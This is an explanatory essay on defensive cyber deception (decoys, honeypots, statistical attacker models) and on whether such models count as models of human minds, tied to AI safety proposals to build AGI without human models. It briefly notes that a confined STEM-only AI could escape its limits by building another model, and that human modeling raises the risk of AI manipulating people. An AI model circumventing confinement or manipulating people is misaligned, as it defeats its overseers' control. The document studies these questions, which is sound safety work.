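# Whether statistical models of attacker behavior count as models of minds

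## Decoys, attacker models and the proposal to build AI without human models

In computer security, a decoy is a fake server, file, account or credential that a defender places where an intruder is likely to touch it. Legitimate users have no reason to touch it, so a single touch is good evidence of a break-in. A honeypot is a decoy computer or service that also logs everything an intruder does to it. *Demystifying Deception Technology* (Fraunholz, Duque Anton et al., 2018) traces the defensive use of deception to Cliff Stoll in 1986 and Bill Cheswick in 1991, who answered an intruder in real time with made-up responses. Later decoys include false passwords stored beside a user's real one, invented database rows, and patched security holes that still look open and lead anyone who tries them into a honeypot.

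Software can do much of the work of choosing and adjusting decoys without an explicit account of attackers' psychology. It can fit a model to the recorded actions of past intruders, keep whichever decoy attracts the most intruders, or train against a simulated attacker. Whether such software still contains a model of someone's mind is partly a philosophical question and partly an experimental one. The answer has practical importance for proposals in AI safety to build powerful AI systems that do not model people.

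The field's vocabulary is unsettled. According to UKAuthority's *NCSC collects evidence on cyber deception*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) distinguishes tripwires, which detect an intruder; honeypots, which allow observation; and breadcrumbs, the small digital traces that lead an intruder to either. Ferguson-Walter's *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (2022) uses "decoy" only for cheap fake machines and "honeytoken" for fake data. All of these are decoys in the broad sense of the word.

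There is decent evidence that decoys work on people. Ferguson-Walter describes a three-person red team (professionals who attack a network to test it) that aimed 83% of its exploits at decoys, although decoys made up only 19% of the machines on that part of the network. When attacks failed, the team suspected its typing or its tools before it suspected the machines. In a later phase, the experimenters told the same team that the network contained decoys when it contained none. The team spent a lot of time looking for them and confidently identified real machines as fakes. These results support only weak conclusions, because the study had just three people, who all went through every phase in order. The follow-up, the Tularosa study, recruited more than 130 professionals and assigned different people to different conditions. Where decoys were present, every participant set off a decoy alert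 before exploiting a real machine. Participants who had been warned of possible deception went after twice as many decoys, on average, as those who had been told nothing.

In that last result, participants acted differently on the network depending on what they had heard about it, which is odd if a decoy is just a trap that people either step on or miss.

### The tuning loop

A decoy that attackers don't believe is worse than no decoy. In a pilot with 121 organizations and 14 suppliers, the NCSC found that badly configured tools may miss intruders and give defenders a false sense of security, and that decoys need constant fine-tuning (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*). Defenders tune by repeatedly choosing a decoy, observing the response and adjusting.

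*Planning and Integrating Deception into Computer Security Defenses* (Almeshekah and Spafford, 2014) describes the loop for a human defender. The defender first chooses a goal, then the attacker's reaction that would serve it, then the attacker's biases that might produce that reaction, and finally what to fake. Before installing anything, the defender also chooses channels for monitoring the attacker and works out what could go wrong. Once the decoy is running, the attacker may believe it, suspect it or disbelieve it. The defender cannot see which and has to judge from the attacker's behavior. An attacker who believes the decoy acts at the wrong time or place, wastes resources, or delays and stops. If the attacker seems suspicious, the defender either withdraws the decoy or strengthens it, often by adding more true information around it. The defender then revises the analysis of the attacker's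 biases.

One of Almeshekah and Spafford's examples shows how much psychology goes into this. They recommend that a defender who fakes an outage to put off someone probing the network use a message about scheduled maintenance that asks the visitor to return in three hours, rather than simply reporting that the network is down. Their reason is a well-known finding that people tend to rate a detailed story as more probable than a short one, even though each added detail can only make it less probable.

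These authors consider psychology central to deception. They argue that deception works on what attackers perceive, whereas ordinary security controls deal with what attackers do. *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (Zhu, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) likewise describes the key idea of deception as manipulating an attacker's beliefs. Yet the defender can run the loop without thinking about beliefs, by changing the message, counting how many visitors leave, and changing it again.

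### The server named "payroll-backup"

An intruder who has entered a company's network with a stolen password might find a file server named "payroll-backup". The server is a decoy that raises an alarm when anybody opens it, but a real server with that name would hold bank details worth stealing. The intruder has to decide whether to open it without knowing whether it is real.

A belief is what an agent takes to be true. It guides what the agent does, and it can be false. The defender wants an intruder to believe, falsely, that the decoy "payroll-backup" is a real backup server. In one family of formal models that Zhu and colleagues review, a list of "facts" records the true attributes of each machine, and a separate list of "beliefs" records what the attacker takes those attributes to be. The defender's deceptive actions change the second list. For "payroll-backup", the fact is "decoy" and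 the belief is "backup server", and the deception lasts as long as the two differ.

A desire is what an agent is trying to bring about. Formal models write it as a goal, a reward or a utility (a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent). Belief and desire produce a choice only in combination. Let $p$ be the probability, in the intruder's own estimate, that the server is real. Let $V$ be the value of the payroll files to the intruder and $C$ the cost of setting off an alarm. If the intruder weighs gains against losses, opening the server is worthwhile when

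$$pV > (1-p)C, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C}{V+C}.$$

If the intruder would lose three times as much from detection as the files are worth, they should open the server only when more than 75% sure that it is real. The defender can therefore tempt the intruder by making the server more convincing or its supposed contents more valuable.

Predicting that the intruder will open the decoy because they want bank details and think it contains them requires theory of mind, the capacity to predict or explain what others do by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to them. People routinely make such predictions without using formulas.

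A defender could also describe the same intruder with a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. For instance, the intruder might respond to an unfamiliar server with "payroll" in its name by opening it with probability 0.3, scanning it first with probability 0.1 and passing it by with probability 0.6. A defender with enough logs could estimate these numbers by counting. The policy doesn't include the intruder's reasons, so it would look the same whether the intruder passed the server by out of suspicion or out of a lack of interest in payroll.

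A latent variable falls between these two descriptions. It is a quantity that a model infers from data but that never appears in the data. A honeypot's log records login times, commands and file names, but not $p$. An intruder who checks the dates on files before opening any of them looks warier than one who copies them all, though, and a model could use such differences to estimate $p$, which would then be a latent variable. Not all latent variables are mental. A model might infer from the timing of commands which hacking tool is in use, which is not a state of mind.

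An attacker model is any part of a defensive system that predicts, scores or simulates what an intruder will do. A program that chooses the decoy server's name might use a behavioral model, which is an attacker model fitted only to the actions in past intrusions, with no variable labeled as a belief, goal or bias. Such a model might predict that 30% of intruders will open "payroll-backup" and 4% will open "srv-07". The program might instead rotate through names and keep the one that intruders open most, in which case it is doubtful whether it has an attacker model at all. Or it might train against a simulated attacker, which is a program that plays the intruder.

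Each of these methods could arrive at "payroll-backup" for much the same reason: people expect a server with that name to hold payroll records, and some of them want those records. This fact about people explains why the name works, but it doesn't establish whether the program contains anything corresponding to the fact or only receives counts shaped by it. Nor do the labels on the program's variables.

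### A proposal to leave people out

In 2019 Ramana Kumar, a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *Thoughts on Human Models*, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or beyond the human level. Most work on making such systems safe has them learn what people want from what people say, do or approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant called for more work on designs that avoid this and avoid modeling people in general.

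Their definition of a human model is broad. It covers models of human preferences as well as approaches aimed at "modelling or imitating other aspects of human cognition or behaviour". Because of the "or" before "behaviour", modeling behavior alone is enough to meet the definition. Read literally, it therefore includes a system that predicts which files human attackers will open, even if nothing in the system resembles a belief.

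A narrower reading is possible. Kumar and Garrabrant also count human models among the procedures for evaluating what people want, and their example is a model that predicts whether people would approve of a described outcome. A table of attackers' favorite file names does nothing like that. The essay is also about AGI, and a program that renames servers is far from AGI. But one of their practical suggestions supports the wide reading. They want to lower the chance that advanced AI develops human models "by default", and they expect a system trained in a software-generated world to be much less likely to develop them than one trained on human text and video. On this view, a system can end up with a human model that no designer intended, which is also the worry about a program that keeps whatever works.

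They also concede that it may not be possible to exclude human models completely. In a section on implicit human models, they point out that even tasks that seem independent of people leak some information about human motives. Their main example is designing a mass transit system, a task that is hard even to state without describing the human riders. Abstract puzzles are a subtler example, because they contain information about whoever made them. Tuning a decoy leaks much more than a puzzle does, because the task is to attract somebody, and a measure of success such as "number of intruders who opened the server" is a record of what attracted them.

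Kumar and Garrabrant discuss the mutual information between a system's knowledge and human preferences, a measure from information theory of how much can be learned about one from the other. Mutual information comes in degrees, but they also call the choice to model humans a "configuration bit", a switch to set early and then leave alone, because they think human modeling is worth doing very well or not at all. The two ideas fit together awkwardly, since a designer who sets the switch to "off" still has to decide how much information about people counts as off, and the essay names no threshold. Kumar and Garrabrant say they do not intend their arguments to be decisive.

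Hubinger, a researcher at the same institute, describes a more concrete design in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). He calls it STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and refers to Kumar and Garrabrant for its motivation. The developers train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics. They also use transparency tools, which examine the inside of a trained network, to make sure that its reasoning stays within those problems.

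Hubinger acknowledges three drawbacks. Confining the system to STEM problems could severely limit its usefulness, though he thinks work on problems such as protein folding might still bring enormous benefits. The system could not help align other AI systems with people, because its own safety depends on not modeling people. The confinement may also fail, since a model limited to permitted subjects could still build another model that deals with forbidden ones.

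The two parts of the design test different things: what goes into a system, and what is inside it afterwards. A program that tunes the decoy "payroll-backup" on the logs of human intruders fails the first test. It might still pass the second if an inspector found only a table of names and frequencies inside it. A program trained only against simulated attackers could pass the first test, because its training used no human data, but fail the second, because it had learned to track what the attacker believes the server to be.

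### Three questions

The question of whether an attacker model "is a human model" combines three questions that can have different answers for the same piece of software.

*Does the model represent mental states?* This question is about the model's structure. A count of how often intruders open "payroll-backup" and an estimate of $p$ may predict the same action, but only the estimate appears to describe what the intruder believes. Deciding whether a model is in fact about beliefs, whatever its variables are called, requires separate criteria.

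The mental states being modeled may not be human ones, because the intruder may be a program. Alford and Applebaum (2021), in *Towards Causal Models for Adversary Distractions*, observe that research on generating decoys has made great progress at fooling human adversaries, but that slowing down automated ones may call for different strategies. They found that decoys can slow an automated attacker's decision process, by an amount that depends greatly on the types of fake object. If the intruder at "payroll-backup" is such a program, $p$ may be a number stored in its memory, and a defender who estimates $p$ has not modeled a human, unless the program itself copies how people behave. Even with human intruders, one can ask which humans are being modeled. The professionals in Ferguson-Walter's experiments attack networks by contract, and she treats them as a separate population from criminals.

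Kumar and Garrabrant name four dangers that excluding human models was meant to remove: human checks on a system's output become less independent of the system, bugs have worse consequences (including the manipulation of people), the system may mistreat minds that it simulates, and unplanned agents may arise inside it. An attacker model could represent real human beliefs and still be too small and specialized to bring back any of these dangers, while a model that contains no beliefs could make the system that uses it very good at misleading people.

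## What would make a model of behavior a model of a mind

The labels on an attacker model's variables aren't enough to determine whether it represents the intruder's state of mind, and a trained network may have no labeled variables. Philosophers and psychologists have developed several criteria that don't depend on labels, though mostly while asking which things have minds, or which animals understand that others have minds.

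Whether a defender's model represents a mind doesn't depend on whether the intruder has one. A table of counts can describe a human intruder without representing the intruder's beliefs, while a more complex program can model a script as having beliefs even if the script only tries every server on a list in order. The model also doesn't need to have a mind to represent one. Much of the philosophical literature is about having a mind, so its criteria need some adapting before they apply to attacker models.

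### Predictable as a believer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett says that people take the "intentional stance" when they predict a thing's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) explains that, on his view, anything we can usefully predict this way counts as an intentional system. Roughly, he thinks that having a belief means being reliably predictable when treated as a believer.

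Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues that beliefs are more than a convenient fiction by comparing them to centers of gravity. A center of gravity is an abstract point that nobody could find by cutting an object open, but physics uses it because it represents real forces well. By his definition, a pattern in data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every bit, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern. For example, a frame of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits to transmit dot by dot, but a description such as "alternating bars of ten dots, with the following exceptions" may reproduce it in fewer.

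The same test works on an intruder's log. Suppose the log records 9,000 occasions on which an intruder found a server and either opened it or moved on. Copying out the record takes 9,000 bits, one for each choice. Suppose also that the rule "opens whatever seems to hold bank details, unless something about the server seems wrong" gets all but 300 choices right. Listing each exception takes about 13 bits, so the exceptions take about 3,900 bits in total, which leaves about 5,000 for stating the rule. That is room for several sentences, which is enough if the reader already has a description of the servers, so the pattern is real by Dennett's definition.

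A rule about names, "opens anything with 'payroll' in its name", might predict just as well. Dennett imagines a restaurant that puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign produces a certain belief more reliably in New York than in Tokyo, and its perceivable meaning predicts how many people it draws better than the color of its lettering does. In the same way, if the defender renames "payroll-backup" as "salary-archive", the rule about names no longer applies, but the rule about what the server seems to hold makes the same prediction as before.

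Even if an intruder has beliefs, a model can predict the intruder without describing those beliefs. Dennett shows why with the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, in which the cells of a grid switch on or off according to one rule about how many of their eight neighbors are on. A big enough arrangement of cells can work as a computer and play chess against itself. An observer who applies the rule to every cell will predict the whole future of the grid without error, but may never learn that a chess game is going on. An observer who treats the arrangement as a chess player can work out its likely next move without calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, but will occasionally be wrong. The first observer predicts more accurately, but only the second has a model of a player who wants to win.

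Dennett rejects the philosopher Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs are real only if structures in the brain correspond to them, so a defender's model would not have to match anything in the intruder's brain. He also allows that two observers could interpret the same person differently, each predict that person well over the long run, and still disagree about particular cases, with no deeper fact to settle which of them had found the person's real beliefs. If one analyst explains an intruder's choices by wariness and another by a lack of interest in payroll, both may have identified a real pattern.

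The test may be too easy to pass, since people can predict a thermostat by saying that it thinks the room is cold and wants it warmer. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition" to exclude such cases, under which talk of thoughts and wants is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. The script that tries each server in order fails this condition, because "opens the next one" already describes everything it does. A human intruder meets it by slowing down a scan, switching to another stolen account and deleting some tools, because "thinks someone is watching" unifies these three different actions.

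### A table that answers like a person

The philosopher Ned Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it, so even very good behavior is not enough. He imagines a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have recorded every possible conversation of that length in which one party's remarks are sensible, perhaps by working out what one particular person would say at each point. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. After the judge replies, it does the same with the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine's remarks are always sensible, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any cleverness it shows belongs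 to its programmers.

The equivalent for a defender would be a table of every possible session on the network, with the intruder's next command listed beside each. Analysts who understood intruders extremely well could fill it in. The table would correctly predict that a certain intruder opens "payroll-backup", backs away if the file dates look odd, and goes back for a file that somebody has since moved. But the entries would only be commands that the analysts worked out by reasoning about what the intruder thinks, and no part of the table would correspond to those thoughts.

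Block adds that the conversation machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by a cosmic accident, with no programmers, because its processing is too simple. On this view, whether an attacker model has the right structure doesn't depend on whether its entries come from human logs, analysts or chance. The source of the data may still matter a great deal to a rule against modeling humans.

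One objection is that such a table would be too large to build. Block roughly estimates that it would hold $10^{1500}$ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Even a network session with 30 possible commands at each of 40 steps gives about $10^{59}$ sequences. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He also considers amending the definition of intelligence to require sensible responses without resources that grow exponentially with the length of the task. He points out that anyone who adopts this definition has conceded his main point, because it places a condition on how the system works inside.

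That exchange is useful for attacker models because they have to fit on real computers. A program of ordinary size that predicts long and varied sessions well can't be using a complete table, so it must be exploiting regularities. That doesn't settle whether any of those regularities amounts to a belief, and Block offers little help. He argues that creatures with very different inner processes from ours could be intelligent, and says that his machine lacks a certain "richness", but admits that he can't say much about what this is. He therefore gives a way to rule some systems out but no way to rule others in. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes even his way of ruling systems out, maintaining that the machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behavior, not its processes.

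Late in the paper, Block describes another device, closer to what a defender might build. It is a robot whose computer contains a description of your psychological mechanisms. When someone asks the robot a question, the computer receives a description of the question, deduces what you would answer, and makes the robot say it. Block suspects that the robot does not think, though he concedes that his case for this is incomplete. Whether or not it thinks, the robot clearly represents a mind, because it computes with a description of one. An attacker model built this way would be a model of the intruder's mind even if the model itself did not think.

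### Reading minds or reading behavior

Comparative psychologists have worked for decades on a problem much like the defender's. In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, reports that researchers have disagreed from the start about how to interpret positive results. Much like a program watching an intruder, a chimpanzee watching a rival sees behavior and acts on some expectation about what will come next, and it can't be asked what that expectation is based on.

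*On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* describes a typical experiment by Brian Hare and colleagues. A low-ranking chimpanzee watches someone hide food in a space it shares with a dominant chimpanzee. Later, it prefers to approach the food if the dominant one did not see it being hidden. The low-ranking chimpanzee seems to take account of what its rival has seen. But it might equally have learned that dominant animals go after food if their eyes were open and pointed toward it when it was hidden, which is a rule about eyes and bodies rather than minds.

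Daniel Povinelli, Jennifer Vonk and Derek Penn are the best-known critics of the mind-reading interpretation. The difficulty they press, known as the "logical problem", is quite general. A mind-reader can't perceive a mental state directly. It has to start from something observable, infer the state, and predict an action from that:

$$\text{cue} \rightarrow \text{mental state} \rightarrow \text{predicted action}.$$

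For every such chain there is a shorter one that starts and ends in the same places:

$$\text{cue} \rightarrow \text{predicted action}.$$

An experimenter controls the cues and records the responses, but the results fit both a rule that links cues directly to responses and a chain that runs through an inferred mental state. Adding cues makes the rule longer but doesn't rule it out. Penn and Povinelli (2007), in *On the lack of evidence that non-human animals possess anything remotely resembling…*, complain that the field can't even agree on what it would mean for an animal without language to understand the concept of a mental state. It is just as unclear what this would mean for a program without variable names.

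Povinelli and Vonk also try to explain why people so readily interpret behavior as mind-reading. People attribute thoughts and wants to others, assume that others do the same, and immediately treat certain behavior as evidence of it. According to *Chimpanzee minds*, this is why most researchers and the public are comfortable granting chimpanzees a theory of mind by default. An engineer who watches a program withdraw a decoy just as an intruder grows wary may be tempted to assume the program has one too.

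A natural test is whether the model can predict what someone will do when they are mistaken. In the standard false-belief test, a child hears about somebody who puts an object away and leaves. The object is moved while the person is gone, and the child has to say where the person will look for it on returning. Predicting the old place seems to require a grasp of the person's belief, since the object is no longer there. Heyes, in *Apes Submentalise*, discusses an eye-tracking study by Christopher Krupenye and colleagues in which great apes accurately anticipated the actions of an agent with a false belief. But a rule about behavior can also explain this result. Kano and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self experience to anticipate*, acknowledge that apes might have relied on the rule that agents search for things where they last saw them.

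*Minimal theory of mind* describes a middle position, a capacity that can succeed systematically on many false-belief tasks without representing beliefs as such. In one version, the animal tracks which objects have been in another agent's field of view (those the agent has "encountered") and expects the agent to act only on those. A defender's program could do the same by listing the files each intruder has displayed. Unlike a record of commands, this list would explain why two intruders on the same server head for different places. It would still not be a full account of belief, because people also believe things they have been told or have worked out.

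### One state between cues and responses

The psychologist Andrew Whiten proposed telling the two kinds of chain apart by how many chains there are. In his view, an animal represents a mental state when it groups a variety of causes and effects under a common internal code, or "intervening variable". *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner, 2016) describes this as the closest thing to a criterion that both sides could accept.

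Suppose four cues affect whether an intruder trusts "payroll-backup": all the files have the same date, no employee has logged in for a week, the server's replies are oddly uniform, and its password was left in plain sight. Suppose five responses depend on these cues: disconnecting, switching to another stolen account, copying one small file as a test, checking whether the machine is a simulation, and scanning more slowly. A model that connects each cue directly to each response needs $4 \times 5 = 20$ links. If every cue feeds a single state, "takes it for a decoy", and that state drives every response, the model needs only $4 + 5 = 9$.

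This is a small case of compression in Dennett's sense, and the saving has a price, which makes the hypothesis testable. Let $w_{ij}$ be the strength of the connection between cue $i$ and response $j$. With 20 separate links, all the strengths can differ. If the influence passes through one state and effects simply add up, then

$$w_{ij} = a_i b_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the effect of the cue on the state and $b_j$ is the effect of the state on the response. The relative weight of two cues must then be the same for every response. If identical file dates do three times as much as uniform replies to make an intruder disconnect, they must also do three times as much to make the intruder switch accounts.

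This regularity in a log is evidence about the intruder but not yet about the defender's model, because a model with 20 separate links will reproduce the same proportions if it is fitted to such an intruder. The two designs make different predictions after a new cue. Suppose intruders begin to notice that the server's fan speed never changes, and the model is updated on a few cases in which this cue led them to disconnect. A model with separate links learns only the link from the cue to disconnecting and needs more data to learn the other four. A model with a shared state learns that the cue raises "takes it for a decoy", so it immediately predicts the other four responses too.

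Bugnyar and colleagues tried something like this with ravens, which hide food and guard it from thieves. When other ravens could watch through an open window, a raven hiding food finished faster and returned less often to improve the hiding place. The experimenters then taught each bird to look through a peephole into the next room, where a person was hiding cheese that the bird could then take. In the test, they closed the windows, opened one peephole and played recorded raven sounds from the empty room. The ravens had never hidden food in front of an open peephole, and there was no other bird whose gaze they could follow. They still finished sooner and returned less often than they did with everything closed, so a cue they had learned while taking food affected two different behaviors when they were hiding it.

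The result is suggestive, but it comes from nine ravens. The claim that they treated the peephole like an open window is based on finding no significant difference between the two conditions, which is weak evidence with so few animals. As a group, the ravens also showed no significant preference for hiding food on the side of the room that the peephole didn't overlook. Results with other species vary. Kano and colleagues report that apes can use their own experience to anticipate what another agent will do, while *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports a negative result for dogs.

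### Is the state only a count of cues?

Critics of Whiten's proposal can accept the shared variable and deny that it stands for a mental state. Andrews (2005) notes ample evidence that chimpanzees use abstract categories in tasks unrelated to minds, such as judging whether things are the same or different. A variable between cues and responses might therefore stand for a category of situation or behavior. In the decoy example, "takes it for a decoy" might just be the number of odd things about the server. A program that counts these oddities and predicts retreat when the count is high has nine links, but it does not appear to represent what anyone believes.

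The objection is a good one, but counting and believing are not as far apart as it suggests. As before, let $p$ be the intruder's probability that the server is real, and let $p_0$ be its value before the intruder notices anything. If the cues $c_i$ are independent of one another once it is settled whether the server is real or a decoy, probability theory requires that

$$\log\frac{1-p}{p} = \log\frac{1-p_0}{p_0} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(c_i \mid \text{decoy})}{P(c_i \mid \text{real})}.$$

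The right-hand side is a starting value plus a weighted count of cues. If the cues are independent, an ideally rational intruder's belief would therefore change like a count, and nobody could distinguish a model of the belief from a model of the count by their predictions.

A model of the intruder's belief and a model that counts odd cues make different predictions when something explains the cues. Suppose the intruder begins with a probability $p$ of 0.9 that the server is real, then notices that all the files have the same date and that nobody has logged in for a week. If each of these is four times as likely on a decoy, the odds that the server is a decoy rise from 1 to 9 to 16 to 9, and $p$ falls to 0.36. Then the intruder finds a message saying that the company restored the server from a backup a week ago and hasn't reopened it to staff. This explains both oddities if the server is real.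 If they are equally likely on a decoy with the same message, and the message is equally likely on a real server and a decoy, $p$ returns to 0.9, but the count of oddities is still two. An intruder who would lose as much from an alarm as they would gain from the files opens the server when $p$ is above 0.5, so the belief model predicts that this intruder will open it, while the count model predicts a retreat.

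A critic can add a rule that the message cancels those two cues. This fixes the count's predictions, but each new explanation an intruder might come across needs another rule. Eventually the rules together do everything that an estimate of belief would do. Dennett would then see little left to argue about, while Block would still want to know how the program produces its answers.

### Four criteria

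These disputes yield four criteria for attacker models. Each is a matter of degree, and a model can meet some without the others.

One criterion is that the model predicts the intruder about as well as a person could by ascribing beliefs and desires. A frequency table may do this for "payroll-backup" but fail for "salary-archive", so the range of situations matters as much as the accuracy. Meeting this criterion is by itself weak evidence that the model represents a mind, because Block's lookup table would also meet it, as would a cell-by-cell prediction of Dennett's Game of Life chess player.

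One criterion is that the model contains a variable linking many cues to many actions, such as one that functions as the attacker's belief that the system is a decoy. The more varied the cues and actions, the better the model meets the criterion. It is a good sign if a new cue quickly comes to produce all the old responses. A variable that only links file dates to disconnection hardly counts. A simple count of oddities meets this criterion quite well, so the criterion alone can't settle whether a model of behavior is a model of a mind.

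A model of a mind should correctly predict what an agent will do when the agent is mistaken. An intruder who opens a decoy to steal payroll files has usually mistaken it for a real server, but a model may be able to predict that choice from the decoy's name alone. A better test keeps the network the same and varies what the intruders have seen. Suppose one intruder lists the payroll files, the defender moves them to another server, and a second intruder then lists them there. The first intruder should return to the old server, and the second should go to the new one. A model that uses only the files' current location will send both to the new server. A model that stores what each intruder last saw will get both right, as would the minimal theory of mind. Harder cases involve beliefs that come from hearsay or inference, such as those of participants in the Tularosa study whom the experimenters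 had warned about deception.

If a variable in the model represents a belief, editing it should change the model's predictions coherently. Suppose an engineer lowers $p$, the intruder's confidence that the server is real, and leaves every recorded cue unchanged. The predicted chance of opening the server should fall, and the chance of checking for a trap should rise. A tally with fixed links could also produce those changes, but a belief should combine with what the intruder wants. Lowering $p$ from 0.9 to 0.6 should stop an intruder who needs to be 75% sure the server is real, but make no difference to one who needs to be 50% sure. If the intruder wants to map the company's decoys, a lower $p$ should make the server *more* attractive. Dennett remarks that finding a predictive pattern of this kind means finding a causal power, which experimenters can test by manipulating variables. They can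 change the variable directly in a program, whereas with a raven they can manipulate only what the bird sees and hears.

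## Models fitted to the logs of intrusions

Records of earlier intrusions are the easiest data for an attacker model to use. Cowrie, a honeypot program that imitates a server with remote login, writes a line for every event in a visit: the connection, the usernames and passwords tried, each command, each downloaded file and the disconnection. Each line gives the time and the visitor's network address.

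The log doesn't record what the intruder saw, thought or wanted. The operator can look up the text the honeypot sent back, but not whether anyone read it. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes a defender in this position as "blind and passive", able to observe an attack's effects on the target but not to question the attacker. The paper is about AI agents, whose internal messages stay on the attacker's side, but a human intruder's thoughts are no easier to record.

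Analysts often discard more information before they fit a model. Deshmukh, Rade and Kazi (2019), in *Attacker Behaviour Profiling using Stochastic Ensemble of Hidden Markov Models*, reduced Cowrie's logs to 19 kinds of event. Some of these distinguish commands that delete from commands that write, but none depends on a file's contents, so opening a payroll file and opening a lunch menu count as the same event.

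Logs omit what the intruder wanted, with one exception. Some attackers now run AI agents on computing power stolen from other people's AI services. If the stolen service is a decoy, the agent sends its instructions to the defender. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports that the security company Symantec captured one agent's full instruction set this way.

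### From counting to neural networks

Designers fit most models of intrusion logs by maximum likelihood, which means setting the model's parameters to the values that make the logged sessions most probable.

A Markov chain predicts the next event from the current one alone. For a session with events $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_T$, fitting maximizes

$$\prod_{t=2}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_{t-1}),$$

multiplied over all sessions. The solution is just counting. If intruders listed files 1,000 times and opened a document straight afterwards 275 times, the estimate is 27.5%. This is a policy in which the "situation" has shrunk to the last command.

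A hidden Markov model adds a latent variable, the state $x_t$. The state can change at each step, and each state has its own probabilities for the events. Since nobody recorded the states, the likelihood has to add up every sequence of states that could have produced the session:

$$\sum_{x_1,\dots,x_T} P(x_1)\,P(y_1 \mid x_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_{t-1})\,P(y_t \mid x_t).$$

The usual way to fit these models is the Baum-Welch algorithm. It starts with random values for the model's parameters, calculates how probable each state was at each step, re-estimates the parameters as if those probabilities were counts, and repeats until the likelihood stops rising. The designer chooses the number of states but not what each one stands for.

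A recurrent network, such as an LSTM (long short-term memory network), updates a long list of numbers after each event and computes the next probabilities from that list. A transformer, the design behind current language models, computes them from all the earlier events directly and gives some of them more weight than others. Both maximize

$$\prod_{t} P_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. The prediction can now depend on the whole session, and no part of the network comes with a label. Finding out what it represents takes inspection of its internals.

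Deshmukh and colleagues compared most of these kinds of model on 22,499 sessions from 2017. The Markov chain predicted 72% of next events correctly, a single hidden Markov model 77% and an LSTM 86%. Their own method, which combines 38 hidden Markov models fitted to sessions of different lengths, predicted 90.82% correctly. They suggest that such predictions could help a defender understand "the mindset of the attacker".

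These accuracies are weaker evidence about mindsets than they look. Several of the 19 events are the honeypot's own bookkeeping, such as opening and closing a log, and predicting them requires no insight into the attacker. The combined method gave by far the most weight to the number of steps so far, ahead of every hidden Markov model's prediction. The data also predates attacks by AI agents.

### From a prediction to a decoy

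A prediction becomes a choice of decoy when the defender puts a value on what the intruder might do. Let $h$ be the session so far, $d$ a possible decoy, and $v(a)$ the defender's gain if the intruder takes action $a$. The defender picks the decoy with the largest

$$\sum_a P(a \mid h, d)\, v(a).$$

This works only if earlier intruders were shown different decoys. A log from a honeypot that always showed the same files supports a cruder policy, such as adding more fake files of the kinds intruders tend to open.

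*An Adaptive Multi-Layered Honeynet Architecture for Threat Behavior Analysis via Deep Learning* (Möller, 2025) describes a prototype that chooses how elaborate a decoy to give each visitor. An LSTM processes the sequence of network events, and a learning program uses its output to decide whether to move the visitor from a simple sensor to a full honeypot. The program is rewarded for the amount of log data collected, which Möller admits a noisy and unskilled attacker could inflate. He didn't have enough live data to test the design in the field.

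Other designs would sort intruders by type. *SoK* (2025), a survey of honeypots and language models, recommends simple static decoys for scripted bots and elaborate real systems for skilled humans. For AI agents it recommends honeypots run by a language model, though it presents their advantage as a conjecture. A defender who follows this advice has to infer the intruder's type during the session.

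### One opened document

Suppose 70% of intruders are scripts, which open a document with probability 0.05 after listing files, and 30% are people, who do so with probability 0.8. Both list files equally often, so a listing alone doesn't help distinguish them. Within each type, what an intruder does after one listing doesn't affect what they do after the next.

A one-step Markov chain fitted to these intruders predicts that a listing leads to an opened document with probability

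$$0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.275.$$

The chain's prediction depends only on the last event, so it is still 27.5% if an intruder opens a document and then lists files again.

Now give the model a latent type, "script" or "person", that stays fixed for the session. (This is a hidden Markov model whose state never changes.) After the intruder opens one document, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{person} \mid \text{opened}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.275} \approx 0.87,$$

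and the prediction for the next listing becomes $0.87 \times 0.8 + 0.13 \times 0.05 \approx 0.70$.

The difference can change which decoy the defender chooses. Suppose the defender can offer either a fake document or a fake database, and that scripts connect to the database with probability 0.6 and people with probability 0.2. The decoys are equally valuable when they work.

| After the first listing | Probability of "person" | Opens the fake document | Connects to the fake database |
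|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence yet | 30% | 27.5% | 48% |
| Opened a document | 87% | 70% | 25% |
| Opened nothing | 8% | 11% | 57% |

A defender who uses the one-step chain always offers the database, but one who uses the model with a latent type switches to offering the document as soon as the intruder opens a document.

The defender might also choose a decoy to learn about the intruder. Pasquini and colleagues measure how useful a decoy is for this by how far apart two attackers' responses are on average, from 0 if they always respond alike to 1 if their responses never overlap. For a yes-or-no response, this is the difference between the two probabilities, so the document scores 0.75 and the database 0.4. The document is therefore better for identifying the intruder, although the database is more likely to catch them at the start of a session.

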